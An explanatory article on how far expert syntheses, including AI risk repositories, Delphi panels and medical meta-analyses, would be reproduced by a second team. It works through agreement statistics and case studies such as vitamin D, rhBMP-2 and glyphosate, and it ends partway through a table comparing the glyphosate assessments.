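# How reproducible are the expert syntheses used to set AI risk priorities?

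## What expert syntheses are and how their reproducibility is measured

An expert synthesis is a document in which a team gathers existing evidence or expert judgement on a question and gives an overall verdict. Governments, regulators and AI developers rely partly on these documents when they decide which AI risks to address first. Each team has to make choices as it prepares its synthesis. If a second competent team would have put different risks at the top of the list, a government that follows the synthesis is partly following the habits of the people who happened to write it.

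Most measurements of the reproducibility of expert syntheses come from medicine. Hardly any cover syntheses of AI risk, so expectations about those rest largely on the results of repeating reviews of health treatments.

AI policy draws on three kinds of synthesis. In a systematic review, a team finds, selects and appraises studies by rules it states in advance. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) searched for published classifications of AI risks and sorted what they found into 24 groups. By the 2026 version, they had extracted 1,725 risks from 74 documents for use by developers, regulators, auditors and researchers. Many systematic reviews in medicine also contain a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of several studies into one estimate that can inform treatment guidelines.

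An expert panel collects judgements instead of studies, for decision-makers who must set priorities before good data exist. A common form is the Delphi study, a survey in rounds in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and may revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 24 AI risks with 272 experts. An assessment report is a broad, mostly narrative synthesis that appointed experts write for policymakers. Current examples are the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues and the preliminary report of a 40-member scientific panel on AI, which the United Nations scheduled for presentation to governments in Geneva in July 2026.

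### The stages of a synthesis

Cochrane, which produces reviews of health evidence, divides a review into ten steps in *Selecting studies* (2022). Every synthesis involves six kinds of decision, even when nobody writes them down: framing the question, searching for material, choosing what to include, grading it, combining it, and wording the conclusion. The AI Risk Repository is a convenient example of these stages because its developers documented what they did.

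The way a synthesis frames its question limits what it can include. Slattery and colleagues wanted broad classifications of risk that cut across sectors and places, so papers on a single sector or a single type of risk were out of scope, regardless of quality. A later synthesis can also reuse an earlier one's frame. Saeri and colleagues took their 24 risks from the repository, and all five researchers who ran the panel had also co-authored the repository. The two documents are therefore not independent evidence about which risks belong on the list.

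The repository team searched Scopus, a database of academic papers, and seven preprint servers on one day in April 2024, in English only. Together with citation searches and early expert suggestions, this produced 17,288 records. Two reviewers then screened titles and abstracts using software that learns from their decisions and moves the records most likely to be relevant to the front, and the team stopped after 7,945. The software's settings affected the order considerably, since one of four papers that the team already regarded as essential ranked several thousand places down under the first model but among the first two records under a second.

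Inclusion criteria are the rules that decide which studies or documents count as evidence. The repository team read 91 documents in full and kept 43, using two exclusion rules added after it registered its plan. It then added 31 from later recommendations. Of the resulting 74 documents, 21 came from the database search, 13 from following citations and 40 from people who recommended them. A second team could rerun the search exactly, but it would consult other people and would probably hear of other documents. Medical evidence also suggests that this stage is a weak one. In *A new method for testing reproducibility in systematic reviews was developed*, Pieper, Heß and Faggion (2021) repeated the whole process of one review on a sample of its records and found the biggest disagreements in the selection of studies.

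Grading means judging how much weight each piece of evidence deserves. Medical reviewers, for example, assess how far a trial's design could have biased its result. The repository doesn't rate how likely or severe its risks are, and the expert panel was meant to supply those ratings. Combining takes different forms. A meta-analysis yields a weighted average, a panel averages its members' ratings, and the writers of an assessment report weigh the material in prose. Slattery and colleagues combined their material by sorting it into categories. They started from a published classification of language-model risks and changed it until the rest of the material fit, and they acknowledge that this starting point influenced how they sorted everything afterwards.

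The wording of the verdict comes last. Lewin, Oxman and colleagues (2009), in *SUPPORT Tools for evidence-informed health Policymaking (STP) 8*, warn health officials not to read "no evidence of effect" as "evidence of no effect". Two teams with identical evidence can still report different verdicts if one writes that researchers have not demonstrated a harm and the other writes that the harm is unlikely.

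### Repeating the method and answering the question afresh

The question of whether a second team would agree can mean two things. Page, Moher and colleagues (2021), in *The REPRISE project*, use "reproducibility" for reanalysing the same data by the same steps and "replicability" for a new study of the same question. But researchers still often use the words interchangeably, as Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses*, so plain descriptions are safer. Repeating the method means that different people follow the same written procedure and compare results. Answering the question afresh means that different people get only the question and choose their own procedure.

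Page and colleagues planned a version of each test. They would assign each of 30 reviews to one team, with detailed information about the original methods. They would give two more reviews to 15 teams, and each team would receive the studies and an outcome to examine but almost nothing about the original methods. Each of these teams would decide which results to use, whether to combine them and how. The second test would still not be a completely fresh start, because the original reviewers had already done the searching and the main selection.

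The easiest way to repeat the method is to redo the arithmetic. In *Reproducibility of meta-analytic results in systematic reviews of interventions*, Nguyen, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tried this for 121 meta-analyses, using the original data and calculation. In 104 (86%), both the estimate and the width of its confidence interval (the range expressing its statistical uncertainty) were within 10% of the original. Seven differed by more, and ten lacked the necessary data. None of the differences reversed the direction of an effect or changed whether the interval included "no effect".

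Hamilton and colleagues began at an earlier stage of the review process. Two experienced reviewers who had not seen the original results rescreened the full texts, re-extracted the numbers and recalculated ten meta-analyses. Eight of the ten did not meet the 10% threshold, and five still did not after the team investigated the discrepancies and corrected its own mistakes. Yet only one of the ten results changed in direction or statistical significance, and after the corrections none did. This is fairly reassuring, but ten is a small sample, and the team could use only reviews that described their methods unusually completely, so an average review might well be less reproducible.

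Answering the question afresh is a harder test to pass than repeating the method, because a written procedure settles many disputes in advance. Someone who repeats the repository's method must leave out single-sector documents, whether or not that seems sensible. A team that has only the question may keep them, search in Chinese, start from another classification and add its own severity scale. Analyst discretion (choices that the stated rules leave open and competent people may make differently) then enters at all six stages, and a difference at an early stage changes the material for every later one. The harder test also matters most to a policymaker who wants to know whether a second team would reach the same verdict. A high score for repeating the method shows that the original team described its procedure well and carried it out carefully, but not how much the verdict depended on choosing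 that procedure.

A single reviewer coded each risk in the repository. Slattery and colleagues write that they have not checked whether independent users can sort new risks consistently, which is the easier test. They recommend a trial with coders from outside the team.

### Reliability and correctness

Reliability is the degree to which different people get the same result. A reliable result can still be wrong, and Hamilton and colleagues note that their findings do not show the original estimates to be valid. Publication bias is the standard medical example of how two teams can share an error. Trials with positive results are more likely to be published, so two teams that search the same journals will both miss the unpublished trials with disappointing results and agree on an estimate that overstates the treatment's benefit. Something similar could happen with AI. Slattery and colleagues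 found risks from interactions among several AI systems in only 7% of the frameworks they reviewed. Teams that ranked risks by how often the literature mentions them would all place this one near the bottom, whether or not the risk is small.

Forecasts about AI usually can't be checked against known answers. McHugh's 2012 article on the most common measure of agreement cites a remark by Jacob Cohen, the statistician who devised it, that judgements normally have no criterion of correctness. McHugh nevertheless takes 80% agreement to mean that 20% of the data are wrong. This is true only if every answer the raters agree on is right, which nobody can check without known answers.

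Disagreement is more informative than agreement in one respect, since two incompatible verdicts cannot both be true. But not all disagreement comes from error. Page and colleagues separate errors, such as overlooking an eligible study or mistyping a number, from differing judgements about what to include and how to combine it. When Hamilton and colleagues re-screened 185 documents, the new reviewers disagreed with the original ones on 13. The team traced four of these to incomplete or incorrect instructions from its own coordinator, four to vague criteria in the original reports and three to mistakes by the new reviewers. It could not explain the other two. Better instructions and a second check would remove most differences of this sort.

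They would not remove the difference between a team that counts only recorded harms and one that also accepts forecasts. Both positions are defensible, and they will produce different lists of priorities. Making the teams give one answer would hide from the reader that the verdict depends on this choice. Saeri and colleagues make a similar distinction for expert panels, between artificial disagreement, which arises when experts misread a definition or have not thought a question through, and genuine disagreement.

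### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Cochrane's *Selecting studies to include in the review* requires at least two people to decide independently whether each study qualifies. Agreement between them can be measured as the percentage of studies on which they make the same decision, but this percentage can mislead badly. Bland's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* gives an invented example in which one observer answers "yes" to 20 of 100 cases and "no" to the rest, while a second answers "no" to all 100. They agree on 80% of the cases, even though the second could have answered without looking at any of them.

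Cohen's kappa (κ) is agreement between two raters after subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (p − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p is the observed proportion of agreement and pₑ is the proportion that would arise if the two raters' decisions were unrelated. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose that two reviewers screen 200 papers for a review:

| | B includes | B rejects | Total |
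|---|---|---|---|
| A includes | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| A rejects | 15 | 140 | 155 |
| Total | 45 | 155 | 200 |

The two reviewers agree on 170 of the 200 papers, so p is 0.85. Each reviewer includes 22.5% of the papers and rejects 77.5%. If their decisions were unrelated, both would include a paper 5.1% of the time (0.225 × 0.225) and both would reject it 60.1% of the time (0.775 × 0.775), so chance agreement is about 65%. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.57, which means the reviewers achieved a little over half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

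Whether 0.57 is good enough depends on the convention used. The scales that Bland reproduces label values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", whereas McHugh considers any value below 0.60 inadequate. Bland's formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.43 to 0.71 for this example, so even 200 papers are too few to tell whether the reviewers' true level of agreement meets McHugh's threshold.

Kappa also falls when one of the categories is rare. If the same reviewers again disagree on 30 papers, 15 each way, but jointly include only 5, raw agreement is still 85%, but chance agreement rises to 82% and kappa drops to 0.17. McHugh describes a laboratory study with 94.2% agreement and a kappa of only 0.555, and doubts that the chance correction is always fair, since it treats raters as if they might be guessing on every item. McHugh recommends reporting both raw agreement and kappa. Hamilton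 and colleagues report 13 discrepancies in 185 documents, which is 93% raw agreement, and a kappa of 0.82.

For the AI Risk Repository, only raw percent agreement is available. Before screening, two reviewers judged the same 23 randomly chosen records and agreed on 21, or 91%. If each had included one record that the other rejected, and both had rejected the remaining 21, kappa would be slightly below zero. If both had included the same ten records and still disagreed on two, kappa would be about 0.83. The 91% is consistent with either case, but the lower value is more plausible because relevant records were so scarce in this search that a random 23 probably contained very few.

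### Measuring agreement on a ranking

Kappa in this form suits decisions with separate categories, such as include or reject. It suits a ranked list of priorities less well, because it ignores how large each disagreement is. If two teams' rankings of 24 risks differed only by a swap of first and second place, kappa would count that as heavily as a swap of first and last.

Spearman's rank correlation (ρ) takes into account how far apart each risk's two ranks are. If there are no ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a risk's two ranks and n is the number of risks. Identical orderings give 1 and exactly reversed orderings give −1. This is still insufficient for priority-setting, because every place on the list counts equally while a government may act only on the first few. Suppose a second team swaps the risks in places 1 to 5 with those in places 6 to 10 and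 leaves the other 14 alone. The rank correlation is 0.89, but the two top fives have no risk in common. If the second team instead keeps the top five in order and reverses the remaining 19, the correlation falls to about 0.01, although anyone who funds work on the top five would do the same under both lists.

Counting the risks that appear in both top fives answers the practical question more directly. This count also needs a chance baseline, because two top fives drawn at random from 24 risks share about one risk on average. An overlap of one is therefore not evidence of agreement. Near-ties also need careful interpretation. In the panel of Saeri and colleagues, the two highest-rated risks both scored 3.49 out of 5, so a second panel that ranked one above the other would hardly contradict the first.

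The underlying scores need a separate comparison. McHugh warns that correlations can seriously overstate or understate agreement. If one panel rates every risk one point more severe than another panel does, their rank correlation is 1, even though only one panel may have judged the risks severe enough to act on.

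## How often independent reviews of one question disagree

Tests of whether a second team agrees with the first differ mainly in how much of the first team's work the second team receives. A team that gets the finished data only has to redo the arithmetic, and the recalculations by Nguyen and colleagues showed that this rarely changes the result. But reviewers often don't supply even the data. Nguyen and colleagues asked 118 authors for data files or code; 22 sent something and 83 never replied, so the team had to take most of the numbers from the published reports. A team that gets only a description of the methods, or only the question, has to do much more of the work itself and so has more chances to reach a different result.

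### Repeating a review from its written methods

Hamilton and colleagues tested the searches and the meta-analyses of the ten health reviews in their sample separately. Two information specialists, each with over 25 years' experience, independently tried to re-run the 46 database searches with their original date limits and succeeded with 45. The original reviewers had reported the number of records retrieved for 43 searches. One specialist's count differed from the original by more than 10% in 25 of these, and the other's in 21.

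The specialists differed from each other by that much in only 14 of 45 searches, but they had first compared notes and corrected their own errors. This suggests that much of their disagreement with the original reviewers came from details missing from the published reports. The specialists suspected syntax errors, unreported limits, and differences between platforms used to search the same database.

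A difference in the number of records found may not matter, since most records in any search are irrelevant. Whether it mattered here is unknown, because the repeated meta-analyses did not use the new searches. The two reviewers who redid them received the full text of every article that the original team had included or cited as excluded, so they could not have found a relevant trial that the original search had missed. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that inconsistencies seldom affected the pooled estimates meaningfully, but that conclusion covers only reading full texts, extracting numbers and calculating the estimates.

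Even in these steps, the teams often differed. In four of the ten reviews, the new reviewers made the same inclusion decisions as the original ones. But in a review of surgery for oesophageal cancer, kappa was only 0.31, because the original team had used 8 of 12 articles and the new reviewers accepted 11. The numbers the two teams took from the articles also differed in 19 of 46 cases (41%) for reasons other than software. Few of these differences were plain mistakes by the original reviewers. More often, someone had to read a value off a graph, or an article gave several suitable results and the review did not state which one to use.

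These differences at first put most of the ten results outside the 10% threshold. Only one result changed in statistical significance, and none did after corrections. That change came from a mistaken decision about one study, after the coordinator did not pass on a rule about length of follow-up.

The corrected figure of zero is uncertain. Hamilton and colleagues ran two sensitivity analyses, which test whether changing an analytic choice changes the result. In one meta-analysis, they removed results they had reconstructed from survival curves with a method that works poorly when an article omits certain patient numbers, and a statistically significant effect stopped being significant. In another, they added a study whose averages they had to estimate from medians and ranges, and the effect reversed direction. Competent reviewers could decide either way in both cases, and these two changes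 raise the count of meaningful differences from zero to two in ten. The sample is also so small that zero in ten is compatible with a true rate of up to 28%.

The choice of reviews probably favoured agreement as well. Only 10 of 300 reviews qualified, because Hamilton and colleagues required a full search strategy for every database, the number of records from each search, a list of the studies in the meta-analysis and usable results for each study. Most reviewers report less. Hamilton and colleagues cite an evaluation of 41 health reviews, fewer than a third of which gave enough information for someone else to repeat the decisions about which studies belonged in each synthesis. They also accepted only meta-analyses of ten or fewer studies. With fewer studies, two teams have fewer decisions on which to differ, but each study has more weight, so one different decision can change the result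 more.

The study is part of the REPRISE project and is smaller than Page and colleagues had planned. It covers ten reviews instead of 30 and omits the test with 15 teams, so it can't show how much teams' results would differ without the original reviewers' methods to guide them.

An older study checked more of the review process and found more problems. In *Errors in the conduct of systematic reviews of pharmacological interventions*, Ford, Guyatt and colleagues (2010) looked for all published reviews of drug treatments for irritable bowel syndrome and found eight with suitable data. They applied each review team's own eligibility rules to the trials, looked for trials the team had missed, extracted the numbers again and recalculated 16 pooled effects. In five of the eight reviews, between 13% and 29% of the included trials broke the review's own eligibility rules. Six review teams had missed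 a total of 17 eligible trials. Every review contained data extraction errors, which affected 15 of the 16 pooled effects.

When Ford and colleagues recalculated the 16 effects, five changed by at least 10%, and another four changed in statistical significance. These results are much worse than those Hamilton and colleagues report, for several possible reasons. Ford and colleagues looked for missing trials, which Hamilton and colleagues' design ruled out. They also covered only one field and only reviews published up to 2008. Finally, they treated their own reading of each trial as correct, whereas Hamilton and colleagues allowed for their own mistakes and found several.

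Other evidence suggests that Ford and colleagues' result is relatively high. Hamilton and colleagues applied their definitions to an earlier re-extraction of data from 201 reviews of adverse events and found that 42% of the meta-analyses were not fully replicable, but fewer than 10% changed in direction or significance.

### Two teams with the same manual

Two teams can also review the same question at the same time, which avoids the problem of incomplete published methods. *Reproducibility of systematic literature reviews* (Thompson, Bandera and colleagues, 2008) compared reviews by a US centre and a UK centre of how diet and physical activity are linked to endometrial cancer. Two cancer research charities had commissioned the work for a report with public health recommendations. The centres shared a detailed manual, a list of databases and a coordinator, but each wrote its own search strategy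 and decided for itself when to pool studies.

The centres judged 310 papers relevant between them but agreed on only 166 (54%). Half of the other 144 papers appeared in only one centre's search. The rest appeared in both searches, but one centre rejected each of them, nearly always based on the title and abstract. Agreement was 58% for papers in English and 27% for papers in other languages.

Despite this, the pooled estimates were similar for most of the foods and body measures that Thompson and colleagues compared. For body mass index, both centres found about three times as much risk in the highest group as in the lowest. The estimates were similar mainly because many of the disputed papers did not affect them. One centre counted old papers, repeated publications from the same study and reports on series of patients as relevant, but left them out of its meta-analyses. The centres disagreed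 far more about marginal papers than about central ones. When each centre named the papers it would be worried to see missing from another team's review, both had included 120 of the 138 (87%).

The exception was animal fat. One centre estimated that the odds of endometrial cancer were 1.85 times as high among people who ate the most animal fat as among those who ate the least, and the other estimated 1.37. The second centre counted fat as a nutrient as well as fatty foods, and included two studies of a different design. Neither decision was an error, but the manual had evidently not defined "animal fat", and this affected the result more than dozens of missing papers did.

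### Two teams with the same data

The comparison in which reviewers had the least reason to disagree concerns rhBMP-2, a bone-growth protein that surgeons use to fuse vertebrae. After a controversy about its side effects, including cancer, the manufacturer Medtronic gave its trial data to a data-sharing project at Yale University. The project commissioned two leading review centres, at the University of York and Oregon Health & Science University, to answer the same questions. Both received the records of all 2,091 patients in 17 trials, with the same funding and the same time, and neither knew what the other was doing. *Comparison of two independent systematic reviews of trials* (Low, Ross and colleagues, 2017) compares their reports.

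The most important difference was whether the teams pooled different types of spinal surgery in their analysis. The York team pooled all types, after checking that the effect did not seem to vary between them. The Oregon team analysed most outcomes separately by type, because the operations and their risks differ. The table gives some of their estimates, with 95% confidence intervals. A relative risk of 1 means no difference from a standard treatment. For the physical health score, a positive number favours rhBMP-2.

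| Outcome | York | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Successful fusion (relative risk) | 1.14 (1.03 to 1.25) | Surgery from the front: 1.05 (0.88 to 1.24); from the back: 1.16 (0.96 to 1.41) |
| Physical health (points out of 100) | 1.93 (0.63 to 3.22) | Surgery from the front: 3.68 (0.86 to 6.49); from the back: 1.10 (−0.6 to 2.86) |
| Cancer at 24 months (relative risk) | Not reported | 3.45 (1.98 to 6.00) |
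| Cancer at 48 months (relative risk) | 1.98 (0.86 to 4.54) | 1.82 (0.84 to 3.95) |

The estimates for fusion hardly conflict. Oregon's figure for surgery from the back is slightly higher than York's overall figure. But Oregon split the patients into smaller groups, which widened its confidence intervals, and both intervals include "no effect". The York team therefore concluded that rhBMP-2 increases fusion rates, while the Oregon team concluded that it has "no proven clinical advantage over bone graft".

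On cancer, the two teams agreed closely at 48 months, and neither found a statistically significant increase. Only the Oregon team also reported a result at 24 months, when the increase was significant. It therefore put more weight on possible harm in its conclusion, but advised caution because the cases were so varied. York called the evidence inconclusive.

Even with both reports available, deciding whether the two syntheses agree takes some judgement. Both teams thought that any benefit to patients' pain was too small to matter clinically, and both saw an unresolved question about cancer. A health service deciding whether to use the product routinely would get much the same advice from either report, but a surgeon whose patient's bones are unlikely to fuse without help might not, because York reported that it improved fusion. Low and colleagues call the findings broadly similar but acknowledge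 that they disagreed among themselves about how to interpret the two sets of conclusions.

Low and colleagues point out that their design should have made agreement more likely, because the two teams did not have to find the main evidence and had agreed on common aims with the project before they started. Teams that had to search for their own evidence would have had more reasons to differ.

### Reviews written without coordination

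When policymakers find two reviews of the same question, the reviews usually weren't planned as a pair. In *Systematic Differences between Cochrane and Non-Cochrane Meta-Analyses on the Same Topic*, Useem, Brennan and colleagues (2015) identified 40 such pairs of meta-analyses on heart and circulatory disease. Each pair matched a meta-analysis from Cochrane, whose reviewers follow a standard set of methods, with one from outside it. Both had to cover the same condition, treatment and outcome and appear within five years of each other.

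Of the 344 trials in the pairs of reviews that Useem and colleagues could compare, only 129 (37.5%) appeared in both reviews. The later review's access to newer trials could not fully explain the differences in 15 of the 32 pairs with known differences, and in four of those 15, both reviews came out in the same year.

Useem and colleagues classed the results of 15 of the 40 pairs (37.5%) as discrepant. In seven pairs, one result was statistically significant and the other was not. In three, both effects pointed the same way but one was at least twice as large. In the remaining five, the effects differed in direction, but none of the estimates was statistically significant and several were close to zero. No pair had one team reporting a significant benefit and the other a significant harm.

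If we count only changes in direction or significance, as Hamilton and colleagues do, 12 of the 40 pairs (30%) disagree. That is more than the one in ten that Hamilton and colleagues initially found when a new team followed the original team's methods. The comparison is rough because the studies cover different fields and Useem and colleagues took every published result at face value, errors included. Still, the difference is in the direction we would expect if a shared procedure settles many disputes in advance.

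Two of the pairs show how loosely overlap in evidence is connected to agreement in results. In 2004, two teams published meta-analyses of whether omega-3 fatty acids reduce deaths. One used six trials, and the Cochrane team used the same six and 38 others. Only the smaller meta-analysis had a statistically significant result. In 2011, two teams published meta-analyses of whether statins reduce deaths. The meta-analyses shared only 5 of 26 trials, but their results were not discrepant on any of the three criteria.

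The disagreements also followed a pattern. In six of the seven pairs that differed in significance, the significant result came from outside Cochrane, and non-Cochrane reviewers reported larger effects on average. Useem and colleagues can't tell which group was closer to the truth. But if a research community's habits push its results in one direction, several of its reviews can agree without showing a policymaker what an outside team would have concluded. Readers may also favor larger effects. In the three pairs where one effect was at least twice the other, other researchers had cited the reviews with the larger effect 130 times and those with the smaller effect 32 times, though three pairs are too few to show a general rule.

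Published pairs could also exaggerate disagreement. A team that reaches the same answer as a recent review has less reason to publish, and journals have less reason to accept its paper. The commissioned pairs avoid this problem because their sponsors decided to compare the results before anyone knew them.

### Choosing between conflicting reviews

Researchers have counted 24 systematic reviews on vitamin D and bone fractures alone, many of them in conflict. In 1997, Jadad and colleagues published an algorithm for choosing among conflicting reviews. The user first checks whether the reviews address the same question and, if they do not, chooses the one closest to the decision at hand. If they do, the user checks whether they contain the same trials. If the trials are the same, the user compares the quality of the reviews and, if that is equal too, how the reviewers extracted and combined the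 data. If the trials differ, the user compares the selection criteria. If the criteria match, the choice depends on the searches and on how the reviewers applied the criteria. If the criteria differ, it depends on matters such as publication status, language restrictions and whether the reviewers had data on individual patients.

Lunny, Thirugnanasampanthar and colleagues (2022), in *How can clinicians choose between conflicting and discordant systematic reviews*, tested whether two groups using the same algorithm to choose between conflicting reviews would pick the same one. They found 21 published studies that had used the algorithm. One team member removed the original choice from each study, and others reapplied the algorithm to the same set of reviews. They chose a different review in 13 of the 21 cases (62%).

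Lunny and colleagues attribute this to the lack of practical instructions in the original algorithm. Before they could use it, they had to agree on detailed rules for each step, and they recorded eight videos to explain them. The algorithm is an ordered list of questions, but it still leaves most of the decisions to the user. For example, users have to compare the quality of the reviews, but they can use any of several checklists to do so.

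In 18 of the 21 cases (86%), the review that Lunny and colleagues chose agreed in direction with the original choice, so the two agreed in at least ten of the 13 cases where they were different reviews. This agreement does not necessarily show that the algorithm helps. If nine out of ten candidate reviews find that a treatment helps, two people who each pick one at random will agree on the direction 82% of the time. To test the algorithm, one would have to compare it with random choice.

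### Why verdicts change less often than steps

In all of these tests, teams differ often in the steps and less often in the verdict. Part of the explanation is arithmetical. A meta-analysis is a weighted average, so a disputed study moves the result only in proportion to its weight. If a study has a share s of the total weight, leaving it out changes the pooled estimate by

change = s / (1 − s) × (pooled estimate − that study's estimate)

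as long as the other studies keep their relative weights. Suppose that a meta-analysis finds an average improvement of 5 points on some scale, and that a second team leaves out a study that found 9. If the study had 5% of the weight, the average falls to about 4.8, and nobody would notice. If it had 40%, the average falls to about 2.3, which could well change a recommendation. Two teams can therefore disagree about a large number of small studies without much effect, while a single disagreement about a dominant study can decide the outcome.

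The other part of the explanation is that direction and significance are coarse measures. An effect has only two directions, so even unrelated results would often agree. Significance depends only on which side of a threshold a result falls, so many changes of method can alter it when the result is close to the threshold but not when it is far away. The fusion result for rhBMP-2 was close, and a reasonable choice about how to group the patients was enough to change whether it counted as significant. Reviews can therefore disagree rarely on average but frequently on questions where the evidence is evenly balanced, which are often the questions on which governments ask for a synthesis.

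We can only infer how far this applies to AI. Hamilton and colleagues note that evidence on reproducibility is lacking for anything other than meta-analyses that compare two options, such as a treatment and a placebo. The AI Risk Repository, expert panels and assessment reports are not meta-analyses of this kind. The repository's list of categories may be fairly robust to the choice of documents, because a risk found in one document will often appear in another. Its counts of how often each risk appears are less robust, since they depend directly on which documents are included.

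A ranking is probably more fragile than a verdict on a treatment, which usually depends on a single threshold between an effect and no effect. A ranking of 24 risks has 23 pairs of neighbours, and small changes can reverse any pair whose scores are close. If a government funds work on only the first five risks, the fifth is funded and the sixth is not, even though their scores may be almost equal. Assessment reports have no fixed formula for weighting studies, so a writer who finds one study especially convincing can give it as much influence over the conclusion as the other writers and reviewers will accept.

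## How search and inclusion rules decide what counts as evidence

A study can influence a synthesis only if the team finds it and the team's rules allow it. Before weighing the evidence, the team decides where to search, which words to search for, when to stop, which kinds of document to accept, and which of those documents are relevant and sound enough to use. Competent teams make each of these decisions differently, and each decision narrows the material for the next.

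### From the search to the final list

Systematic reviews in health are fairly easy to find. *Use of existing systematic reviews for the development of evidence-based vaccination recommendations* (Pilic, Reda and colleagues, 2023) cites a study that located 99.2% of health reviews by searching two databases and checking reference lists. Original data are harder to find, because researchers don't publish all of them. *A Case Study of Discordant Overlapping Meta-Analyses* (Bolland and Grey, 2014) compares seven reviews of whether vitamin D prevents fractures. A Cochrane team obtained unpublished fracture data for three trials, and it is unclear whether the other teams asked for any. Searching only databases is also accepted practice, but it misses results that exist only in researchers' files.

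The choice of search terms matters most where a field has no settled vocabulary. When Lunny and colleagues looked for studies that compare conflicting reviews, they searched for "overlap", "discord", "conflict" and several similar words, because researchers use many names for such studies. Searching only for "discordant" would have found fewer studies. Writers on AI risk may describe much the same worry as "misalignment", "loss of control" or "rogue AI", so two teams could easily run sensible searches that return different papers.

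The evidence cut-off date is the date after which a team stops considering new studies. An early meta-analysis of seven trials found that high doses of vitamin D reduced hip fractures by 26%. Newer trials did not confirm the effect, so Izaks (2007), in *Fracture prevention with vitamin D supplementation*, added four of them and repeated the analysis. The original reviewers were not wrong to stop when they did. Pilic and colleagues concede that deciding whether a review is still up to date is subjective and depends on knowledge of the field.

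Teams also differ over which types of document to accept. Pilic and colleagues advise vaccine committees to decide in advance whether to exclude industry-sponsored reviews, because sponsored trials and reviews are more likely to favour the product. Excluding them removes one source of bias, but it may also remove most of the evidence in fields where companies do most of the testing.

Finally, a team filters what is left for relevance and quality. One of the seven vitamin D teams accepted only trials with at least 1,000 participants, which is a reasonable way to avoid small, unreliable studies. This rule alone removed 10 of the 25 trials that the seven teams used between them.

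### Measuring how much evidence two reviews share

Corrected covered area is a measure of how far several reviews rest on the same studies. Imagine a grid with a row for each study, a column for each review, and a tick wherever a review includes a study. Then

corrected covered area = (N − r) / (rc − r)

where N is the number of ticks, r is the number of different studies and c is the number of reviews. Every study in the grid has at least one tick, and a study that appears in only one review isn't an overlap. The formula therefore subtracts one tick per study from the top and one cell per study from the bottom. The result is 0 if no study appears in more than one review and 1 if all the reviews include exactly the same studies.

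If two reviews contain 12 and 15 studies and share 6, their lists have 27 entries but 21 distinct studies. The corrected covered area is therefore (27 − 21) / (42 − 21) = 6/21, or about 29%. For two reviews, the formula always reduces to the number of shared studies divided by the number of distinct studies. Thompson and colleagues studied two centres that agreed on 54% of relevant papers, so the centres' corrected covered area is also 54%.

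Overlap above 15% is conventionally called "very high". That convention is meant for people who summarise several reviews and need to avoid counting the same studies twice. It is a poor guide to whether two teams found the same evidence. The two reviews in the example have 29% overlap, yet 15 of the 21 studies appear in only one of them. The measure also gives a trial of 50 people the same weight as a trial of 50,000, and it falls when one review is older than the other.

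### Vitamin D and fractures

In October 2013, Bolland and Grey found 24 reviews of vitamin D and fractures. They took the most recent one in each of seven leading general medical journals and compared them trial by trial. All seven were meta-analyses, and most did well on a standard quality checklist. Each used between 7 and 20 trials. Six of the 25 trials appeared in only one review, and none appeared in all seven.

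Adding up the inclusions gives N = 89, r = 25 and c = 7, so the corrected covered area is 64/150, or about 43%. The full grid has 175 cells, of which 86 are empty. Bolland and Grey tried to find the reason for each omission, and a count of their reasons shows where the differences came from:

| Why a review left out a trial | Omissions |
|---|---|
| The review's inclusion rules ruled it out | 36 |
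| The trial appeared after the review's search | 30 |
| The trial was eligible, but the reviewers gave no reason for omitting it | 14 |
| The reviewers needed data on individual patients and did not have them | 6 |

Only the 14 unexplained omissions look like possible mistakes, and some of those trials had no published fracture results until the Cochrane team obtained them. Better searching would have prevented at most a sixth of all the omissions, while inclusion rules and dates account for more than three quarters.

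The reviews also reached conflicting conclusions. Three, all by Bischoff-Ferrari and colleagues, concluded that higher doses of vitamin D prevent fractures. Three others concluded that vitamin D without calcium does not prevent them at any dose. The remaining review included only trials that combined vitamin D with calcium, and concluded that the combination prevents fractures.

Much of this conflict depends on what counts as a trial of vitamin D. In most of the trials that Bischoff-Ferrari and colleagues classed as high-dose, participants also took calcium. Counting these as vitamin D trials credits vitamin D with any benefit from the calcium, but analysing them separately leaves much less evidence about high doses of vitamin D alone. Three large high-dose trials also had little or no influence on the main results of Bischoff-Ferrari and colleagues because of their design, and in all three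 the vitamin D group had more fractures. In one of them, 66 of 4,727 people who received injected vitamin D broke a hip, against 44 of 4,713 who did not receive it. Two of the reviews excluded this trial because they covered only oral supplements. That rule is defensible, since an injection is not the same treatment as a tablet, but it removed a result strongly unfavourable to vitamin D.

Even teams that included the same trial often took different results from it. For one trial of more than 36,000 people, the Cochrane team entered all fractures and got a relative risk of 0.98, which is almost no effect. Bischoff-Ferrari and colleagues entered hip fractures in a subgroup and got 0.78. Across the reviews, Bolland and Grey found 16 cases in which teams entered different results for the same trial and type of fracture. In 11 of them, the difference made vitamin D look better than the standard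 analysis would have.

Bolland and Grey consider the Cochrane review the most reliable of the seven. It included the most trials, scored highest on the checklist and reached the least positive conclusion. Their case is strong, but *Hype about vitamin D substitution* reports that critics of a later meta-analysis by Bolland's team objected to its exclusion of every trial that compared vitamin D plus calcium with a placebo. Such trials supply about 40% of the high-quality data on fractures. Critics can reasonably accuse a team of biasing the answer whether it includes or excludes them.

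### Glyphosate and cancer

In 2015, two organizations working under different rules reached different conclusions about whether glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller, causes cancer. In March, 17 experts convened by the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". Later that year, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union, concluded that it is unlikely to cause cancer in people, and all but one of the experts from member states agreed.

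| | IARC | EU assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Documents accepted | Only publicly available data | Published papers and companies' full, unpublished study reports |
| Substance | Glyphosate and commercial weedkillers that contain it | Glyphosate alone |
| Studies of people | The published studies | The same studies |
| Long-term animal studies | Two in mice, five in rats | The same seven, plus two in mice and three in rats |

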